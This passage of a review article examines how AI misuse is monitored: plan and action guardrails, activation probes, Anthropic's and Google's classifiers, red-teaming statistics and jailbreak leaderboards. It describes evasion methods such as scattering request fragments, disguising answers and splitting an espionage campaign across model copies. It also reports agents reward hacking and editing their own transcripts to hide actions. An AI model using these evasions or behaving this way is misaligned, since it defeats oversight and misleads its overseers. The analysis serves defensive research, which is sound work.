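No monitor in the main comparison read the steps separately, so the study doesn't show that reading a whole plan is better than reading its steps one at a time. About a quarter of the risky plans have only one altered step, and a check on single actions might catch many of those. The plans that keep their original last step are a better reason to read the whole plan, since a monitor that looks only at the outcome could miss the change.

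### When the agent departs from its plan

Nobody carried out the plans in Pre-Exec Bench, so the results can't show whether agents follow their plans. An agent could write an acceptable plan and then do something else, by mistake or on purpose.

Plans also change for ordinary reasons. Huang and colleagues describe a typical agent as planning again after it reads each tool's result. A monitor might approve a harmless plan to read and summarise the morning's emails. If one email contains a hidden instruction to forward the payroll file, the danger appears only after that approval.

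One answer is to check each action against the plan just before the agent performs it. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the guardrail receives the current plan, the proposed tool call and its arguments. It can pass the call, block it or send back a correction. If the agent uses up its retries, the system permanently blocks the call and alerts a person. A check like this could detect that the summary plan did not include forwarding a file. The guardrail's rules target common failures, such as missing information in a call, as well as unnecessary calls, so it is partly a reliability tool.

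The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026) also runs before each action, but it reads only the original instruction, the current screen and the proposed action. It can block an action as unsafe or as unrelated to the task, so it would probably stop the agent from forwarding the payroll file, which has nothing to do with summarising emails. But it would miss the nut allergy unless the final screen showed it again, because the guardrail doesn't receive earlier screens.

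*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), by contrast, describes a guardrail that monitors the whole run but intervenes only before the agent's final reply, which keeps delays short and works with many agent systems. In the office example, the guardrail would have all the evidence it needed, but the agent would already have emailed the payroll file. Reading more of a run can help a monitor detect harm, but the monitor can prevent a harmful action only if it checks before the agent acts.

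The agent's reasoning can also reveal what an action is for. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) includes a task in which the agent was supposed to copy image files secretly. Someone making a backup would copy files in the same way. A monitor that read only the agent's actions judged the task harmless, while one that also read its reasoning recognised the covert transfer. For most agents in the study, monitors did better with the reasoning than without it. In rare cases the reasoning made them slightly worse, probably because it led them to interpret harmful actions as harmless.

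### The cost of reading everything

A monitor that rereads the whole history at every step has far more to read than one that checks each message once. With N messages of ℓ tokens each, checking each message once takes N·ℓ tokens. Rereading everything after each message takes

ℓ · (1 + 2 + … + N) = ℓ · N(N + 1)/2.

A monitor that rereads the full history after every message processes 262,800 tokens over 72 messages of 100 tokens, compared with 7,200 if it reads each message once. Running the monitor only when the agent writes reduces the computation, and so does using a small model. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, monitors that read the history of split tasks kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 even with a two-billion-parameter model. But on prompt injection, the AUROC of the monitor that judged actions fell from 0.98 to 0.81 when the researchers replaced a 27-billion-parameter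 model with the small one.

A thorough investigation of real agents can cost much more. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how the evaluation group METR examined a July 2026 incident in which a large group of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments. METR used AI to read them and spent roughly $400,000 on the analysis. Routine monitoring wouldn't need that much detail, but few providers could afford even a fraction of it for every session.

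OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal agents in layers. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People handle the response. Probes are a sensible first layer because they take little compute to run.

### Probes for cheating agents

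Reward hacking means cheating on a task's scoring, for example by exploiting a faulty test instead of solving the problem. It is hard for an output filter to detect because the finished work may look perfect. If an agent is told to work out a solution but copies one from memory, the program it hands in may still be correct.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. The definition seems broad, because its examples include recognising that a task is an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which a model might do without cheating.

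The researchers looked for a sign of this behaviour in the models' activations. They compared average activations on simple, made-up code examples and took the difference as a direction, much as Schwarz did for harmful requests. They searched internet text for the passages that activated this direction most strongly. One described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests rather than in real use. Another described a machine-learning system that used a barely visible signal to hide information it would need later.

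These passages suggest that the direction is related to gaming a measure, not only to code. However, they only describe cheating. A probe that responds to the topic might also flag an honest agent that warns its user about a faulty test. Probes showed this kind of confusion between topic and intent when tested on matched pairs of requests, so an important control would be to run the probe on agents that discuss cheating and then do the task properly.

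Goodfire also reports that its probes catch cases that monitors of the reasoning trace miss, and that they generalize well beyond their training data. The first result is close to the evidence needed for the monitoring claim, but a full test would also compare the probes with an exchange classifier and use independent labels for cheating. Goodfire sells tools for inspecting language models, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

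Probes have one advantage over monitors that rely on a written record, because they score the model's activations while it is running. According to Goodfire, agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to alter their own transcripts to hide what they had done, which could mislead a monitor that reads the transcripts afterwards.

### An espionage campaign in separate tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a real case of a harmful task split into parts. The operation targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and attributes the operation to a group backed by the Chinese state.

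The attackers divided the operation into small technical tasks for separate copies of Anthropic's model Claude, and each task looked legitimate by itself. They also falsely told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main stages.

The second disguise is a problem for every monitor described here, because a real security test can have the same plan and history as an attack and differ only in whether the target has agreed to it. A plan monitor might have read the full plan and approved it. Proof of the client's permission would have helped more than a better reading of the steps.

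Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and, in its report, attributes the detection in general terms to the "sustained nature of the attack". At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second. This fits the argument for reading many steps together, and shows that a history can be suspicious because of its volume as well as its content. But detection was late in that it depended on activity building up. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them.

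Splitting the work between copies of the model also limits what a history-based monitor can do. If it reads each copy's session separately, it has much the same limits as a monitor that reads one action at a time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* suggests watching the agent that hands out the tasks, since its record contains all of them. In this case, some of the coordination ran in software the attackers had built. A provider that can't read such software has to link sessions another way, such as by account.

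The case also shows why a monitor shouldn't rely only on an agent's own account of its work. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work. A monitor that relied on those claims would have overestimated how far the attack had got, so it also needs the tools' actual output.

Anthropic doesn't specify which signal alerted it to the operation, how long the operation had been running by then, or whether any classifier had flagged the earlier requests. It also doesn't say how many genuine security testers the same signal would flag. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether a plan monitor or a probe would have caught the attackers, or how much sooner. Anthropic could also observe only the use of its own model, so its account omits any part of the campaign that used other systems.

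## Evidence from filters in use and from red-teaming

Most of the experiments so far used attacks written in advance, whereas real attackers adapt to the filter they face. Companies imitate this by red-teaming, or paying people to attack a system to find its faults. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic red-teamed four versions of the filters that stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These filters are classifiers that Anthropic trains on example conversations, which language models generate from a written set of rules called the "constitution".

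### Why separate filters for requests and answers failed

The oldest of the four versions had two classifiers. An input filter checked the request, and a smaller output filter checked the answer as the model wrote it, with no access to the request. Anthropic reports that the original 2025 system of this kind cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

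Red-teamers found two ways around this design. They scattered the pieces of a harmful request through a long, harmless text and had the model put them together, so the input filter read only fragments. They also had the model disguise its answer, for example by replacing the names of chemicals with innocuous words. Some of these answers made no sense as instructions to anyone who hadn't read the request.

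In these attacks, as with the agreed word swap in the proof by Glukhov and colleagues, a reader can't tell from the answer alone whether it is harmful. The attacks therefore support the missing-context explanation more than the surface claim. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that a reader can decode many disguises without the request, including common text encodings, so a filter that misses those is itself flawed.

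Disguise also makes the model less capable. One such attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. Because the losses differed this much, someone may find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

### Reading both sides, at two prices

The replacement, an exchange classifier, first judges the request alone, then reads the answer together with the request, in batches of tokens as the model writes it. Reading later helped with many of the scattered requests, which became detectable only once the model had begun to answer, because the model often reassembled the pieces in its own text.

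The new classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To cut the cost, the researchers built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. If the cheap stage costs c₁ per exchange, the expensive stage costs c₂, and the cheap stage passes on a share f, the average cost is

C = c₁ + f · c₂.

The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges, so C was about 0.33c₂ + 0.10c₂ = 0.43c₂. The final system replaced the first classifier with a probe, which used almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, so C fell to about 0.055c₂, an eighth of the previous figure.

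A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't block anyone, so that stage can be crude. OpenAI's system uses this freedom differently, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Its first tier is a fast classifier that determines only whether content is about biology, and a more computationally intensive classifier then examines the content it flags. Schwarz's matched pairs showed that probes often fail to distinguish a dangerous topic from a harmful aim. That would be a serious fault in a filter that blocks content, but it matters much less in one that only selects content for closer examination.

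In a cascade, the second stage never reads what the first stage lets through, so an attacker who can reliably make the weak first classifier confident that an exchange is harmless doesn't need to fool the strong one. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, raised this concern about its own cascades. The cascades cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy, but nobody had attacked them directly.

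### A probe that waits for the harm to appear

The probe in the final system scores each token with a linear function of the activations from all the model's layers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

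During training, the researchers average the scores over 16-token windows, as He and colleagues do. z̄_t is the average for the window ending at token t. In use, the system keeps a running average instead, m_t = αz_t + (1 − α)m_{t−1}, because it then stores only one number between tokens.

The training labels caused a harder problem. Each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a verdict at every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to become harmful. If every position counted equally, training would push the probe to rate the shared paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers therefore gave the positions unequal weights:

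L = Σ_t w_t · ℓ(y, z̄_t), where w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ).

Here y is the label, and ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, ln(1 + e^(−z̄)) if the exchange is harmful and ln(1 + e^(z̄)) if it is harmless. The number τ controls how much extra weight high scores get, and the researchers set it to 1.

Suppose the averaged scores at three points are −4, −2 and 3. The weights are then about 0.1%, 0.7% and 99.2%. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.07, because the two low scores get almost no weight. With equal weights the loss would be 2.06, and training would push the probe to score the harmless opening as more harmful. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 3.03, nearly all of it from the false alarm at the third point.

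The weighting limits what the probe's success can show about timing. A probe trained with equal weights would roughly estimate q(t), the share of continuations that turn out harmful. The weighted loss discourages such forecasting and rewards the probe for reacting once harmful content appears. Anthropic writes that Claude's activations can reflect suspicion of a request before the model has formulated a response. That may be true, but the experiments don't support it because they don't measure how early the probe reacts.

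To compare the probe with text classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. They set every threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of exchanges in a set of ordinary chats. The best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. It did better than the small classifier from the cascade's first stage and almost as well as the larger one from its second stage.

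However, the probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, even though the classifiers were set to the same false-positive rate on ordinary chat. Scientists are the people a weapons filter is most likely to inconvenience.

### Thirty-two serious vulnerabilities would have been more informative than 21

Red-teamers received eight forbidden questions and tried to find a single method for getting detailed answers to them. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the eight questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Language models graded the answers against a list of key points for each question.

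The last column of the table gives 95% intervals calculated from the published counts using a Poisson distribution, which describes how counts of rare, independent events vary by chance. The final system had one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The upper limit is 5.57 because, if that were the expected number, the chance of finding one or none would be e^(−5.57) × (1 + 5.57), or 2.5%. The lower limit is 0.025 because, if that were the expected number, the chance of finding at least one would be 2.5%. Dividing both limits by 0.198 million attempts gives 0.1 to 28.1 per million.

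| System | Protected model | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

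All four intervals overlap. The final system's rate is less than a third of the old system's, but the data are also compatible with no improvement. Overlap doesn't prove that the rates are equal, but if the two systems were equally vulnerable, at least 13 of their 14 vulnerabilities would be in the old system about 15% of the time.

Pooling the three newer systems gives somewhat better evidence. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, or 8.1 per million. If the old and new systems had the same underlying rate, the old one would have 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities about 4.5% of the time. So reading the whole exchange probably helped, though we can't tell from these counts which of the newer designs is best.

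These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't. One person may refine a single idea over thousands of attempts, so the real uncertainty is larger. The denominator also depends on the classifier, because the researchers counted attempts only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. They did this to exclude people using the free access for other things.

The four campaigns also differed in ways that could push the results in either direction. Before testing the cascade, the researchers:

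- raised the maximum reward to $35,000
- replaced four of the eight questions
- gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria
- paid more for attacks that answered every question and less for narrower ones.

Better-informed attackers should find more faults, which would make the later systems look worse than they are. But lower rewards for narrow attacks may have discouraged people from submitting methods that got answers to six or seven questions, even though such methods count as serious vulnerabilities. The protected models also differed, but Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much for the first two systems, because earlier work found that the classifier mostly determines how well the whole system resists attack.

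The pattern is similar for attacks that got answers to all eight questions. Red-teamers found four against the old system, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the cascade or the final system. However, experts outside the reward programme did find such attacks on the cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. Failing to find such an attack in a reward programme is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

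### What produced the improvement

The cost savings are much clearer than the gains in security. The refusal rates in the table include correct refusals, so each rate is an upper limit on the share of all exchanges that the system wrongly refused.

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Share of production exchanges refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% |
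| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. Its refusal rate is 0.05%, which Anthropic reports as an 87% drop from the original 2025 system's 0.38%. The version of the old design used in these tests refused only 0.073%, and the final system's rate is about a third lower than that. The exchange classifier and the cascade refused slightly less than the final system.

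Three changes could explain why newer systems resist attack better: adding the request, adding activations and stopping the answer partway through.

The rate of serious vulnerabilities was roughly half as high with the exchange classifier as with the old system. The exchange classifier checked each answer together with the request, but it also used a larger language model than the old output filter, so either change could have contributed to the drop. A fair test would have used the same model with and without the request. The attacks are better evidence that the request matters, because some of the disguised answers could not be understood without it.

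The test on 7,000 exchanges isolates the effect of activations better than the red-teaming does. Combining the probe's score with the text classifier's let through fewer attacks than either score alone, at the same 0.1% refusal rate. It also did better than a combination of two text classifiers that needed more compute. The probe and the text classifier ranked the exchanges less similarly than the two text classifiers did. This suggests that the probe and the text classifier make partly independent errors, so each can catch some attacks that the other misses.

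This is close to the test that the monitoring claim needs, because every classifier read the request, every system had the same refusal rate, and a separate grader decided which answers were harmful. The result has two weaknesses. The researchers chose the weights for the combination on the test data, although equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger text classifier. The red-teamers had been attacking other defences, so they had no chance to adapt to this one.

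All four systems could stop an answer midway, so that ability can't explain the differences between them. Even the old output filter read answers as the model wrote them. The researchers also didn't compare a classifier that stops answers midway with the same classifier reading finished answers, so these results give no evidence that stopping early improves detection. Using the model's activations did improve detection, and the probe read them while the text classifier was reading the same exchange.

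### A review after the answer

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another Anthropic method, which checks the conversation even later. After Claude answers the user, it receives a short hidden instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a person should review the conversation, and whether it refused, along with a one-sentence reason.

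The review takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation and its intermediate results are still in memory. A separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation again. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, the review adds less than 2% to the computation.

With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged. For conversations marked as high priority, the figure was 94%. Claude reads both the request and its own answer during the review, so the method is effectively an exchange classifier. Most of the harm was still visible to a capable reader at the end of generation, even if it had been settled earlier.

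The labels limit that conclusion, as they do in many studies of early detection. They came from another language model that judged the conversations, so the 78% measures how closely a detector that uses less compute agrees with one that uses more. The share of all harmful conversations that either would catch is unknown.

Larger models were much better at the task. 凤凰网 reports that recall rose from about 16% with the smallest of four models to 96% with the largest, at the same false-positive rate. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, recall on the missing category hardly fell. This result contrasts sharply with the probes' failure on unfamiliar datasets, and it suggests that a capable model depends less on the particular examples in its training. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* similarly argues that detecting misuse is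 a capability that improves with stronger models.

The method does much worse when it is used to block conversations immediately. 凤凰网 reports that the attackers' success rate then fell only from 79% to 54%. The reported explanation is that attackers can see from a block which message caused it, then reword it and try again. Xin and colleagues found the same weakness when they let an attack method learn from the verdicts of OpenAI's moderation service. Another possible reason is that the reviewer is the model the attacker has just manipulated, and the manipulative text is still in the conversation when the review begins.

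The poor result as a live block doesn't contradict the 78%, which comes from conversations whose users received no feedback. The live block faced attackers who could keep trying. A filter's recall depends on what attackers can learn from it as well as on its input.

Anthropic therefore uses self-assessment in the background. Each night, the system groups flags by organisation and sends accounts with several serious flags to Anthropic's safety team. Grouping also makes a 1% false-positive rate more tolerable. If an innocent account has 50 conversations in a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three or more false alarms is about 1.4%. An account with ten harmful conversations, each with a 78% chance of being caught, would almost certainly have at least three flags. Real errors are less independent, since a toxicologist may trigger the same false alarm every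 day.

Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026, self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed. In one case, according to 凤凰网, a single customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, flags led to a group using Claude's coding tool to automate romance and investment scams. These cases show the value of linking many conversations, as in the studies of agents. The drawback is that the action came after the users had received their answers.

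### Google's probes for cyberattacks

Google has put probes into its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. The probes in the study read only the user's prompts, so the results are evidence about input filters, not about harm that appears during the answer.

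Prompt length was the main obstacle. A simple probe averages its scores over all tokens, and a Gemini prompt can contain a million of them. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that score 10 each, and the other 899,900 tokens score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no attack. Training on prompts this long solved the problem but cost 22 times as much.

The researchers instead changed how the probe combines its scores. The design they chose takes weighted averages of the scores over ten-token windows and keeps the highest average. The table compares this design with the simple probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model given the text and written instructions.

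| Prompts | Error | Simple averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | Flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | Missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks that build up over several messages | Missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
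| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Neither monitor was better overall. The probe did better on long prompts and known jailbreaks, and the language model on gradual attacks and stories.

The stories test the surface claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as a natural part of a narrative, and an automatic judge checked that the resulting answers were harmful. The chosen probe missed 9% of the short attacks and 42% of the stories, while the language model's miss rate rose from 9% to 21%. Some stories may have softened the request, but both monitors received the same stories, and the probe's miss rate rose more. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because internal representations are harder to manipulate than outputs. This result is evidence against this, at least for prompts about cyberattacks.

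As at Anthropic, the best results came from combining the probe with the language model, which handled only the cases the probe was uncertain about. One combination had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges for most of the combinations overlapped. The overall error reflects Google's priorities, because it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. A company more worried about missed attacks would choose other thresholds and might prefer another design.

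Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. They also do not resolve whether a probe could usefully flag an answer while the model is still generating it.

### What companies' own reports cannot show

None of these reports can show how much harm filters miss in ordinary use. A refusal rate is easy to measure on live traffic, but measuring recall requires knowing about the harmful exchanges that the filter didn't flag. Suppose a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones and the filter misses 20. Reviewers reading unflagged exchanges at random would have to read about 50,000 on average to find one. A company can narrow the search with a second classifier, but it will then find only the harm that classifier can detect.

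Red-teaming avoids this problem because the researchers know what the attackers were trying to get. Its results apply only to the people who took part, the time they had and the questions they were given. They may not extend to state-backed groups, which have no reason to disclose a working attack for a $35,000 reward.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this because they don't have access to the companies' monitors, as *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* points out, but they can test the finished product. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models from four companies in July 2026, using 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 designed with expert guidance. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as biology or cyberattacks.

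| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The two models with no failures come from the companies whose layered classifiers are described above, which is consistent with such layers working. But the test measures each product as a whole, including the model's training to refuse, so it can't show how much any one filter contributed. It also doesn't show that Google's probes failed, because Google's study was about cyberattacks and most of the areas tested were not. Zero successes in 1,000 random attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, and there were more than 100 million possible combinations. The test also left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, the kind that most weakened self-assessment as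 a live block.

Published error rates also depend on choices that companies can change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that its cyber classifiers will still block some harmless and borderline uses, because the company wants a wider margin of safety for a more capable model. Vetted users can get the same model with looser restrictions under the name Claude Mythos 5.1. This is a practical version of Wybitul's proposal to use verified credentials as context. The system may therefore block an exchange for one user and allow the same exchange for another, so no single false-positive rate describes it.

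A filter can also miss harm because it is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models had access to them without the biological and chemical classifiers. Most could hold open-ended conversations. A setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging, so there was no record of flagged exchanges. The red-teaming of *Constitutional Classifiers++* had found the same kind of fault on a smaller scale, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that a bug in the surrounding software can be as effective as a jailbreak.
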